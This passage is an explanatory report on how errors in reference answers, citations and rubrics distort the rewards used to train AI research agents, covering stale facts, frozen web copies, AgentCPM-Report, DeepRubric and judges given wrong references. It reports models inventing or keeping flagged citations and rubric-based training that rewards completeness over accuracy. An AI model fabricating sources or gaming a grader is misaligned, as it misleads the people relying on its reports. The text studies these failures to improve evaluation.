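These percentages leave out the unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed. In a sample of 600 unknown links from the earlier ExpertQA answers, 11% were dead. If the same is true of the corrected answers, one or two links in a hundred are dead but not counted in the table. The improvement would still be large, especially for GPT-5.1.

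The tool works less well if the model ignores its results. In an earlier trial with GPT-5 nano, a small model, 7.5% of links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds. A developer filtering references can avoid this by having a program delete the flagged links.

Deleting a link doesn't remove the claim it was meant to support. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a report that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with search tools, outside Google's Deep Research product. The report described a system that estimates the number of passengers on a bus from camera images, and linked to a paper on ResearchGate. The address contained a plausible title, but the page did not exist. Without the link, the report would still contain the claim about the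 system and its high accuracy, and a judge might take it as true. The developer has to find a source for the claim or delete the claim too.

A model asked to find another source may choose a live page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. The urlhealth experiment measured whether links worked, but not whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### Checking whether the page supports the claim

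Developers usually have a model read each cited page and decide whether it supports the claim. Li and colleagues tested reports on 100 subjects taken from published survey papers. They had GPT-4o find the passage closest to each cited statement and decide whether the two agreed. In reports from July 2025, the statement matched its source in 78.87% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 72.94% for Gemini Deep Research.

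A model used as a filter will reject some good citations and accept some bad ones. Suppose a reference report has 100 citations, 80 of which support their claims. A filter with the error rates of FACT's checker, 4% on good citations and 8% on bad ones, would remove about 18 of the 20 bad citations and about three of the 80 good ones. The share of citations that support their claims would rise from 80% to about 98%, if the checker does as well on new reports.

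How a developer should treat a rejected citation depends on why it failed. If another page the agent retrieved supports the claim, as in Zhan and colleagues' cases of misattribution, the developer can keep the claim and change the link. If no retrieved page supports it, the claim is suspect, though it could still be true.

Developers can also prevent some of these errors while the agent is writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where citation errors begin in three open-source systems that divide research among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. Most of these were citation mistakes, and about 31% were claims with no support in the material the agent had received. Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it original passages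 from the sources instead of another agent's notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

Even a perfect check of whether a source supports a claim would miss a mistake copied from that source. To catch a wrong year in a news article about a law, the developer would have to compare the article with the law itself.

### Checking authors, titles and other details

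A citation can link to a working, relevant page and still name the wrong author. Li and colleagues found such a case in a report by OpenAI Deep Research, which credited a 2025 paper by "Kulkarni" and others with a method for training models to write database queries. The cited paper did describe such a method, but none of its authors was named Kulkarni. A researcher of that name had published a different paper on the same subject, which the report didn't cite. Li and colleagues suspect that the name came from that paper, through the model's training data. If a developer turned the report's sentence into a scoring criterion, an agent that named the right authors could lose credit.

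*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references from mid-2025 AI systems. Only 22 were fabricated, but 408 had errors in their details. ChatGPT Deep Research fabricated none and got every detail right in 78% of the references it gave.

Newer models still make such mistakes even when they can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete bibliographic records. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the records had no errors. They did better on famous papers (92.7% of fields) than on papers from 2025 and 2026 (65.0%), which suggests that they relied heavily on memory. A reference report on a recent subject is therefore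 more likely to contain wrong citation details.

A program can look up details like these. Rao and Callison-Burch used one to retrieve each paper's official record, which the model then used to correct its first version. The share of records without errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This may overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because they used the same program to collect many of the records that they counted as correct.

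Citation checks also miss every statement that has no citation. Li and colleagues counted an average of 49.6 uncited factual statements per report from Gemini Deep Research and 38.9 per report from OpenAI's. They had two Gemini models search the web and vote on each statement, and the majority judged 92.21% of the statements from Gemini Deep Research and 95.83% of those from OpenAI's to be correct. At that rate, an average Gemini Deep Research report would still contain about four false statements after a developer had checked and corrected every citation.

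## Reference facts that go out of date

A reference report that passes every citation check on the day a model writes it can still contain wrong statements a year later, because some of the facts have changed. An agent that searches the live web finds the newer facts, so stale ones lower the reward most for agents that search well. Stale facts also tend to produce the mix of answers that makes an inherited error harmful under GRPO, because the model relies on its older memory in some attempts and finds a current page in others.

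### A correct answer that a 2025 reference would mark down

Deep Research Bench, a benchmark built by the company FutureSearch, has changed in size. It is separate from DeepResearch Bench, despite the name. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) reported 89 tasks in their paper *Deep Research Bench*, dated May 6, 2025, the month after Gemini produced the DeepResearch Bench references. FutureSearch's website now lists 169 tasks.

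Suppose a reference report from May 2025 gives a figure of 89, and two agents answer the same question today. One repeats 89, and the other finds the current figure, 169, on the website. If the grader uses the reference as an answer key, the first agent gains credit and the second loses it. A judge that compares the reports may make the same mistake if its training data ends in 2025. Checking the reference's citation would not reveal the problem, because the cited paper is still online and still gives 89.

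### How many reference answers expire

The research on expired references covers short answers, not reports. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five sets of factual questions, published between 2017 and 2023, in *When Benchmarks Age*. A model picked out the questions whose answers can change. On July 18 and 19, 2025, a program searched the web for current answers, which a judge then compared with the stored ones. One stored answer still named China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Human annotators accepted 89.52% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers, so some stored answers that were counted as expired may have been right.

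In the table, the fourth column is the product of the second and third. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many percentage points GPT-4o mini lost overall.

| Question set | Answers that can change | Expired among those | Expired in the whole set | Points lost by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% | 0.6 |
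| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% | 3.1 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

The BoolQ figure of 63.78% looks too high. GPT-4o mini agreed with the current answer on 77.78% of the changeable questions and with the stored answer on 73.33%, so it must have agreed with both on at least 51%. The answers to those questions had not changed, so at most 49% of the stored answers could have expired.

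GPT-4o mini was the most up to date of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested. On 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, it gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the stored answer was outdated. It also got credit for some outdated answers, so its net losses in the table are small. On BoolQ, the outdated answers raised the score of Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, by about 1.6 points. Together, GPT-4o mini's net loss and Llama 3 8B's gain narrowed the gap between the two models by about 2.2 points.

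These models answered from memory. An agent that always found the current answer would lose more, up to the share of answers in each set that have expired.

Research questions probably go out of date faster than these. *MoNaCo* (2025) is a set of 1,315 questions that take dozens of web pages to answer. The answers to 34.1% of them change every few years, and another 16.1% are expected to change every year.

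### Dating the question

The easiest remedy is to state the date that the answer should describe. "How many tasks did Deep Research Bench have in May 2025?" will always have the answer 89. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) used a model to rewrite questions this way, turning "Who is the CEO?" into a question about who held the post in 2015. For a report, the developer can add a date to the whole task and give the judge the same date.

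The agent then has to find out what was true in the past, which is difficult when websites overwrite old information. FutureSearch's website shows the current number of tasks. The paper records the old number, but many facts have no such record.

Search engines' date filters work poorly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on about 390 forecasting questions, asking only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened. One page was a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another was a 2016 article next to a link to news from December 2023. The percentages are approximate because a model rated the pages, and its ratings matched those of human annotators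 76.1% of the time.

A page published after the question's date can reveal the answer in a forecasting test. Such a page does less harm in a dated research task. The agent may report a newer figure than the question asks for, but it can avoid this by checking what date each figure describes.

Tying questions to a date also changes what the agent learns. Most people who ask for a report want to know how things stand now, but an agent trained only on questions about May 2025 gets no reward for checking what has changed since.

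### Rewriting references on a schedule

A developer who wants to keep asking about current facts can update the reference answers regularly. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this every day for financial questions, such as a company's latest closing share price. It stores each question with a small program that fetches the answer from a financial data service, so no person or model has to write it. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers (70%) changed at least once. Answers copied from the previous day failed on 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third.

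No such program can update a research report, so a model has to write it again. Shao and colleagues gave a cost of $1.80 per report for OpenAI Deep Research. At that price, new reference reports would cost about $180 for 100 tasks and $36,000 for 20,000 training questions. They would also contain new false claims and invented links, so the developer would have to repeat the checks.

Developers could save money by updating only the facts that are likely to have changed. Wang and colleagues label each question with how often its answer is expected to change, from daily to never. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes a similar classification that also covers whether the rate of change is stable.

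For a benchmark, the larger problem is that new scores can't be compared with old ones. Under RACE, a candidate with a total of 8.0 scores 0.500 against a reference with the same total. If a new reference earns 8.4, the same candidate scores 0.488. Rescoring old reports against the new reference doesn't solve this, because a report that gave 89 in May 2025 was right at the time. Rerunning the old agents would be fairer, but their makers may have changed or withdrawn them.

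Benchmark developers therefore keep the old versions. *DRAGOn* (2025) ties every score to a particular release of its questions. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends testing models on both an unchanged set and a new one and reporting the results separately, because the new questions may differ in difficulty. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, is designed to be updated with tasks drawn from user queries and current web trends.

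Comparability matters much less in training with GRPO, because all the reports in a group are scored against the same reference. A developer can replace the references between rounds of training without making the rewards within any group unfair.

### Giving the agent and the reference the same frozen web

Bosse and colleagues instead built RetroSearch, which lets agents search a saved copy of the web, so that agents tested months apart can read the same pages. When they create a task, a program runs many searches on the subject and saves the pages it finds. The typical number of pages ranges from about 10,000 for claim-checking tasks to 111,000 for evidence-gathering tasks.

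1. It sends the query to a live Google search.
2. It looks for each result among the saved pages and in other archives, such as Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.
3. It removes results that have no saved copy.
4. A model writes a short preview of each remaining page from the saved text, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

People worked out the answers for Deep Research Bench, but a developer could use the same method with a model-written reference. If the reference's author and the candidate both read pages from May 2025, both will find 89 tasks. The candidate can't lose credit for finding a newer page, so more of the difference between the reports comes from the quality of the research.

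The eleven models that Bosse and colleagues tested did slightly worse on RetroSearch's saved pages than on the live web, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.39. Their order was broadly similar. Some models dropped more than the average, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, which fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Missing pages and chance differences between runs may explain part of these drops.

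Building the copy takes a lot of crawling, and the developer has to guess which pages future agents will need. A task can become impossible if the copy is missing a source, or too easy if it is missing a misleading page. The order of live search results can also reflect later events.

Saved pages are also harder to use when a model writes the reference. Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial research products to RetroSearch, so a developer could not have Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research write a reference from the saved pages. The developer would need an agent whose search tool can be replaced, and that agent might write worse reports.

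The copy also goes out of date because newer models' training data covers events after the pages were saved. Bosse and colleagues expect to make new copies and repeat the evaluation periodically. A frozen web therefore needs regular updates too, which cause the same loss of comparability. Some developers use much older copies. For example, *AgentWebBench* (2026) has agents write reports on 331 questions using web pages collected in 2022.

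### How a frozen web can train an agent on old facts

Evaluating agents on frozen pages is fair because they all have the same evidence. Training on those pages, however, also affects how an agent behaves when it returns to the live web. Suppose a newer model has learned that Deep Research Bench has 169 tasks, while the saved pages and the reference both give 89. Reports that give 169 lose credit, and GRPO trains the model to favor the outdated 89.

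Training on short answers already has this problem. Search-R1 trains search agents with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Search-R1 training question asks for India's rank by nominal GDP without naming a year. The stored answer is "seventh", but the correct answer had become "fourth", so an agent that gives the current rank gets no reward. A model classified 12.75% of the training questions as having answers that can change. Zhang and colleagues describe these answers as outdated, but they instructed the model to check only whether the answers can change, so the share that had expired is probably smaller.

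Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the 2018 copy is still widely used. They found that fixing gaps in its coverage improved agents' performance by more than the differences between training algorithms.

Old pages can also override what a model knows, even when the model isn't trained on them. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without it. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini matched current answers 4.44 percentage points more often than the answers stored in the dataset, but with the passage it matched the stored answers 14.89 points more often than the current ones. Seven of the eight models moved toward the old answers when given the passage. An agent that reads only frozen pages would presumably do the same, and a frozen reference would then reward its outdated answers.

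Including the frozen copy's date in the prompt should reduce the harm. "89" is correct for an agent told that today is May 6, 2025, and the agent can learn to look for the answer that fits the date. This works only if the date changes during training or the agent practices on current pages. Otherwise, the agent may learn to ignore the date.

Zhang and colleagues avoided outdated facts by using a fictional world. For about $50, a model wrote some 3,600 documents about invented people, companies and places, and more than 41,000 questions about them. A small model trained mainly in this world scored 10.6% higher, on average across nine benchmarks, than a similar one trained on the live web. However, the benchmarks use short answers, and the higher-scoring model also trained for 200 steps with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

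### Dead links and stale facts

A dead link doesn't show that a page's contents were wrong or have changed. A ministry may remove the page that gave the date of a law when it redesigns its website, and the date will still be right. A program that checks links would flag that source anyway. It would miss the outdated number for Deep Research Bench, because the link to the paper still works.

Developers who delete every claim with a dead link would therefore lose sound evidence. If an archived copy exists, they can link to it instead, then check separately whether the fact has changed.

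A saved copy of the web prevents dead links because pages stay available after their owners take them down. Bosse and colleagues point out that this could give an agent searching saved pages an advantage over one searching the live web.

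## AgentCPM-Report and DeepRubric: rewarding likeness to a teacher's work or to collected evidence

AgentCPM-Report and DeepRubric both trained research agents on saved collections of documents, but they rewarded different things. AgentCPM-Report, released in February 2026, had a stronger model research and write reports, and rewarded its agent partly for resembling that work. DeepRubric, released in June 2026, had models collect evidence and turn it into a checklist, which a judge used to score the agent's reports. A bad source can distort the reward in either system.

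### How AgentCPM-Report learns from its teacher

The AgentCPM models come from the research group THUNLP, Renmin University of China, the company ModelBest and the open-source community OpenBMB, according to OpenBMB's *AgentCPM-Explore* (2025). *AgentCPM-Report* describes a report-writing model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run locally on private data. The model drafts a simple outline, then searches for documents and writes each section. After rereading the draft, it either splits a section into subsections or stops.

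The teacher is Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The developers collected 1,500 research runs from it, one per question. Because the teacher was bad at deciding when to stop, they made it keep expanding each report, up to 12 times, and kept the run only up to the highest-scoring version. They scored the versions on RACE's four qualities, which don't include accuracy, so a false claim did not necessarily lower a version's score.

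Training had three stages:

1. The student learned to imitate about 33,000 of the teacher's actions, taken from 1,200 runs.
2. In a first round of reinforcement learning, it practiced single actions from the other 300 runs, such as writing one paragraph. It tried each action eight times and earned reward partly for matching the teacher.
3. In a second round, it wrote complete reports on 500 new questions, without a reference.

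The student could pick up the teacher's mistakes before any reward was involved, because imitation copies poor citations along with good ones. The first round of reinforcement learning could then strengthen those mistakes.

### Rewards for matching the teacher

The student's reward for a search depends on how many of the teacher's documents its keywords retrieve. Its reward for deciding whether to stop is 1 if it makes the same choice as in the teacher's shortened run and 0 otherwise.

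To score an outline, a judge reads the student's version alongside the teacher's, which according to the prompt "gets a score of 5", the top mark. The teacher's outline serves as an answer key, but the judge scores guidance for the writer, clear structure and logical order, so a wrong date in the teacher's outline may make no difference. Guidance includes covering the whole topic, though, so a judge that takes the teacher's outline as perfect could mark a student down for leaving out a section based on a false claim. The developers also reward outlines for containing reliable information, which should partly offset this.

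Part of the reward for a paragraph is the F1 overlap between the student's citations and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher cites documents a, b, c and d, but d is a poor source and a better one, e, is available.

| Student's citations | Share of them that the teacher cited | Share of the teacher's citations included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |
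| a, b, c | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| a, b, c, e | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| a, b, c and an invented source | – | – | 0 |

The student with the best sources scores 0.75, lower than every other student that cites only real documents. Even a student that leaves the claim without a source scores higher than one that finds a good source. The developers set the score to 0 if any citation is invented, regardless of the others.

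The effect on training depends on the other paragraphs in the group. Suppose citations are the whole reward and GRPO compares four paragraphs. One copies d, two replace it with e, and one invents a source. The advantages are +1.00 for copying d, +0.33 for each paragraph with the better source and −1.67 for the invention. Training still favors the better source, but only a third as strongly as the poor one. If the student then stops inventing sources, and three paragraphs cite e while one copies d, the copy gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The poor reference therefore does more harm once the student has learned to cite only real documents.

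### What the document store and the faithfulness check prevent

During training, the agent searches a local store of 2.86 million documents. About 2.71 million are abstracts of scientific papers, and the other 150,000 are summaries that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote of web pages. A program can easily detect an invented citation because it matches nothing in the store. If the teacher invented a source, a student that copied it would presumably also score 0. As with other saved copies of the web, dead links and newer pages can't affect the score.

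The documents in the store may be wrong. A summary by Gemini may misstate the original page, and an abstract may leave out conditions that the full paper gives. The developers acknowledge that the store limits how complete and current the reports can be.

After ruling out invented citations, AgentCPM-Report also rewards a paragraph for faithfulness, which is how well its factual claims agree with the documents it cites. If document d doesn't support the student's claim, citing it raises the overlap score but lowers the faithfulness score, and the net effect depends on their weights. If d supports the claim but is wrong or out of date, the student gets full credit on both scores.

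### Training without the teacher's reports

In the last stage, the developers stopped comparing the student with the teacher so that the student could explore freely and eventually surpass the teacher. A judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the finished reports on the same four qualities as before. Dropping the comparison prevents new errors from entering through a reference. But the four qualities don't include accuracy, so the student still gets no direct reward for dropping a bad source or false claim it learned earlier.

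| Version of the student | DeepResearch Bench score | Wins on DeepConsult | Expansions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 46.73 | 54.17% | 4.44 |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 48.81 | 56.13% | 8.88 |
| After the last stage | 50.11 | 57.60% | 8.63 |

The final version scored slightly higher than Gemini Deep Research, at 49.71. It scored slightly below its teacher, which got 50.72 using the same writing method without extra training. The student scored slightly higher on comprehensiveness, with 50.54 to the teacher's 50.33.

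These scores don't show whether matching the teacher's citations helped. During the first reinforcement learning stage, the student also learned to expand its reports twice as often. When the developers fixed the number of expansions for the final version, its scores rose as that number increased to about nine. Much of the gain may therefore have come from writing more detailed reports.

The scores don't measure factual accuracy either, and RACE's judge isn't given the citations. A student that learned to copy document d could score just as well as one that cited e. Some benchmarks do score accuracy. Rao and colleagues note that the best system on DRACO, Perplexity's benchmark, got 68% for accuracy.

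### How DeepRubric builds a checklist from evidence

Developers who use checklists usually start with a question and have a model write criteria for it. In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead collected evidence on a topic and then derived both the question and the criteria from it, in four steps.

1. A program picks a topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the topic into a broad question.
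2. The model divides the question into narrower ones, and divides those again, down to three levels below the original. For each question, it retrieves passages and extracts short factual statements. It discards questions that the documents can't answer. The result is a tree with about 55 questions on average, of which 39 are "leaves" that it divides no further.
3. The model picks about five leaves and merges their questions into one research question. It also writes about seven criteria for a good answer. Some 58% of the criteria are factual and have supporting evidence attached, while the rest concern reasoning.
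4. GPT-5.1 checks whether the evidence supports the criteria and whether they fit the question. It keeps, revises or drops each example.

GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the 9,838 examples, dropped 7.9% and kept 0.6% unchanged. The main reason for a revision was usually a mismatch between the question and the criteria. Weak evidence was the main reason in 18.2% of revisions, or about one in six of the original examples, even though DeepSeek had written the criteria from that evidence.

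When the judge scores a report on a factual criterion, it also sees the evidence, so it can check the report against a source and not just against the criterion. The checklist makes up half of the reward, and citations make up another 20%. For citations, the judge mainly checks whether the passages the agent cites support its claims. It doesn't compare the citations with a teacher's list, so an agent that cited the better source e in the earlier example wouldn't lose reward for leaving out d.

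### Results and ablations

DeepRubric-8B averaged 68.3 on three long-answer benchmarks, and DR Tulu, which started from the same base model, averaged 68.2. DeepRubric used 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. Part of the difference came from searching local documents and using different hardware, but DR Tulu also learned from 6.8 times as many reports. DeepRubric scored 43.6 on DeepResearch Bench, below AgentCPM-Report's 50.11, although Zhu and colleagues used only the 50 English tasks.

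To find out how much the evidence tree contributed, they trained versions on the same questions with different checklists, for 75 steps each.

| How models wrote the criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the evidence tree, with revision by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| From the evidence tree, with revision by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the evidence tree, without revision | 65.6 |
| From the question alone | 64.8 |
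| From the question and search results | 63.3 |

Adding search results to the question lowered the score, so access to documents alone doesn't explain the tree's advantage. Results were similar with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on using a stronger model to revise. Differences of about a point could also be due to chance.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the checklists reward accuracy. The developers had DeepRubric-8B write 750 reports, then made a copy of each with three to five facts changed, such as names, dates and whether a result had been replicated. The same judge scored both versions. Counting ties as half, it ranked the original higher in 93.87% of pairs when it used criteria from the tree, and in 86.80% when it used criteria based on search results.

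This is good evidence that the tree's criteria help a judge notice changed facts. But the test treats the original reports as correct, and DeepRubric-8B learned from the same kinds of documents that the criteria came from. If a document contains a mistake, the original report may repeat it and the criterion may reward it, which the test would count as a success.

People also compared a small sample of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written each one. For factual support, they preferred DeepRubric's report in 15 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 8 ties.

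### Where a false source could enter DeepRubric

DeepRubric's Wikipedia copy dates from December 2018. Suppose one of its passages names China as the world's most populous country, which was true then, and DeepSeek turns this into a criterion. The error could then survive every later step:

- DeepSeek extracts statements that are relevant to the question, but its instructions for this step don't ask it to check whether they are still true.
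- GPT-5.1 checks whether the evidence supports the criterion, which it does. When it revises a factual criterion, it may use only evidence from the chosen leaves. This keeps it from adding false beliefs of its own, but also from replacing China with India.
- The judge sees the old passage beside the criterion and has good reason to mark down a report that names India.

The agent searches the same documents during training, so GRPO can push it toward the outdated answer. The same can happen with other frozen copies of the web.

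Zhu and colleagues anticipated misleading evidence. They told DeepSeek to avoid it, or to write criteria with negative weights that would require a report to reject or exclude it. But they told GPT-5.1 to treat negative weights as a problem unless DeepSeek had justified them. Removing such criteria was the main reason for 8.2% of revisions, so these revisions may have removed some of the protection against misleading evidence.

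An invented source is much less likely to enter the reward, because the evidence must come from the saved documents. A real paper with a wrong result could still enter. Each leaf that DeepSeek picks has about three passages, which may reveal a contradiction, but DeepRubric doesn't require a second independent source for each fact.

### Checklists written from a reference answer

When a model writes a checklist from a reference answer, that answer serves as the evidence. Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer puts a full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends a cautious first dose of about 150 mEq. The model turned that figure into an essential criterion.

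In the fixed-weight version of their method, this criterion accounts for about 19% of the reward. An answer would lose that share if it justified a different cautious dose, or if 150 mEq were wrong and it corrected the figure. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which trains models to show clothes on people in images, avoids this problem by counting a candidate's visible errors instead. To do the same for a research report, the judge would have to identify which claims are false.

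A checklist can also contain mistakes that didn't come from the reference. Another of Gunjal and colleagues' questions asks how "immulcifiers" (probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model still wrote seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" could change solubility. It must have taken the term from the question and most of the other requirements from its own knowledge.

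Removing the reference avoids some of these errors but can make the checklist less useful. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, a model scored 35.9% on HealthBench when trained with checklists written from reference answers, 32.0% with checklists written without them, and 34.8% with checklists written by physicians. The references in this test represented expert guidance, so the gain may not apply to unchecked references.

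Gu and colleagues show how a model can learn to write criteria without copying the reference's facts. In one of their examples, about neutralizing soda lime with acid, the original checklist requires an answer of exactly 133.04 cubic centimeters. Their trained checklist writer, which is given only the question, requires an accurately calculated volume but doesn't give a number. An error in the reference's number can't enter this criterion, but the judge has to work out the right volume itself.

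Their method also seemed to work almost as well with bad checklists. The model averaged 70.6 across six benchmarks when trained with checklists for the right questions, 70.0 when trained with checklists for unrelated questions, and 65.9 without training. However, Gu and colleagues used the checklists to guide the model's choice of words, not to calculate a reward. An irrelevant criterion may also be easier to ignore than a plausible false one, so the result is little evidence of how a wrong dose or date in a checklist would affect GRPO.

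Developers can also create a reference without a stronger model. In *Compute as Teacher*, small models combined eight of their own answers and wrote a checklist from the result. On HealthBench, these checklists worked about as well as physicians' checklists for two of the three models. Combining the answers can correct mistakes found in only some of them, but a false claim found in all eight will probably survive. A HealthBench score will reflect that claim only if one of the physicians' criteria covers it.

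Even a checklist with no errors can reward inaccurate reports if it only lists what should be present, because false statements that no criterion mentions don't lower the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on such checklists made answers more complete but less factually correct and worse overall. The paper also includes criteria that penalize errors, such as one requiring that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements. These could lower the reward for adding false statements, but only if the judge can recognize that the statements are false.

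## What judges do when the reference is wrong

A false claim in a reference changes the reward only if the judge acts on it. A judge that detects the mistake could grade candidates against the correct information or follow the reference anyway. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving judges wrong references. They used short factual questions, and no one appears to have published the same test on research reports.

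### Swapping in wrong references

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. They replaced the correct references in two main ways:

- In a random swap, the new reference is the answer to an unrelated question, but of the same type. When the question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer, replaces "Gianluigi Buffon".
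- In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a wrong answer that a person might really give, such as "Jens Lehmann", another goalkeeper.

Models then wrote two short answers to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. The judge graded both against each reference, giving four pairings per question.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict that Lee and colleagues count as right |
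|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Accept |
| Correct | Wrong | Reject |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Accept |
| Wrong | Correct | Reject |

The accuracy measure averages the two pairings that share a reference. With a wrong reference, it is:

accuracy = (share of matching wrong answers accepted + share of correct answers rejected) ÷ 2

| Judge | Questions | Swap | Accuracy with correct references | Accuracy with wrong references |
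|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | Random | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | SciQ | Plausible | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | SciQ | Random | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | NQ-Open | Plausible | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SciQ | Random | 96.0% | 36.2% |

### Obedience as success and as failure

Lee and colleagues count a judge as successful when it follows the reference. They point out that correct answers change over time and differ between regions, and that some datasets deliberately include counterfactual answers. In those cases, a judge that grades by its own knowledge instead of the reference fails at its task. By this standard, GPT-4o did badly and GPT-5 did well.

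When the reference contains an inherited error, higher judge accuracy makes the reward worse, because a judge that follows the reference accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the wrong answer earns on average twice the accuracy minus 1 more than the right one. At 50% accuracy, the judge rewards both equally often. At GPT-5's 98.3%, the wrong answer earns an average of 0.966 more.

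The next table gives the results for SciQ in this form. The shares of correct answers accepted are calculated from the published rejection rates.

| Judge | Random swap: wrong answer accepted | Random swap: correct answer accepted | Plausible swap: wrong answer accepted | Plausible swap: correct answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |
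| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |

When the reference was absurd, GPT-4o usually rejected both the correct answer and the wrong one. A model trained with GRPO would learn little from such a question, because most answers in the group would get the same reward of 0. Llama and Qwen accepted the correct answer more often than the wrong one, so training on their grades would have pushed a model toward the correct answer despite the reference.

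When the wrong reference was plausible, this protection disappeared, and all thirteen judges accepted the wrong answer more often than the correct one on all four question sets. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers and two correct ones to such a question. GPT-5, as the judge, will usually give the wrong answers a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0, so GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +1 and each correct answer −1.

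### Why plausible errors get through

The mistakes in model-written references are usually plausible. Li and colleagues found one invented source whose address had a sensible title, and one wrong author who was a real researcher in the same field. So the results for plausible swaps are the better guide to inherited errors.

These results may even understate the problem, because a real reference will also contain mistakes that the judge believes, and the experiment left those out. Lee and colleagues asked all thirteen judges whether each plausible answer was correct, and kept only the answers that every judge rejected. GPT-5 had therefore rejected these wrong answers when asked directly, yet it accepted them 99.8% of the time on SciQ.

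In another experiment, Lee and colleagues collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the reference. The judge then graded almost as accurately, by their measure, as it had with the original reference. So it accepted candidates that agreed with its own answer and rejected those that gave the dataset's answer. The same could happen when one model both writes the reference and judges, as Gemini 2.5 Pro originally did for DeepResearch Bench.

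The judges were also more likely to override a wrong reference when it named someone famous, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor in *The Elephant Man*, than when it named someone few people have heard of. They would probably be even less likely to override a reference that gave the wrong author for a little-known paper.

Larger models were not consistently more likely to follow the reference, but two models trained to reason before answering followed it more often than their ordinary versions did. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy was 49.3% for the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B and 85.2% for the reasoning version. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the figures were 54.7% and 58.3%.

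Asking an ordinary model to explain its reasoning had mixed effects. For GPT-4o on SciQ, it widened the drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 66.2 percentage points with random swaps and narrowed it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. In one example, the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected a candidate that matched the reference. But with plausible errors, GPT-4o followed the reference somewhat more when it explained its reasoning, so a developer can't rely on explanations to expose mistakes in references.

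### When the judge's memory is wrong

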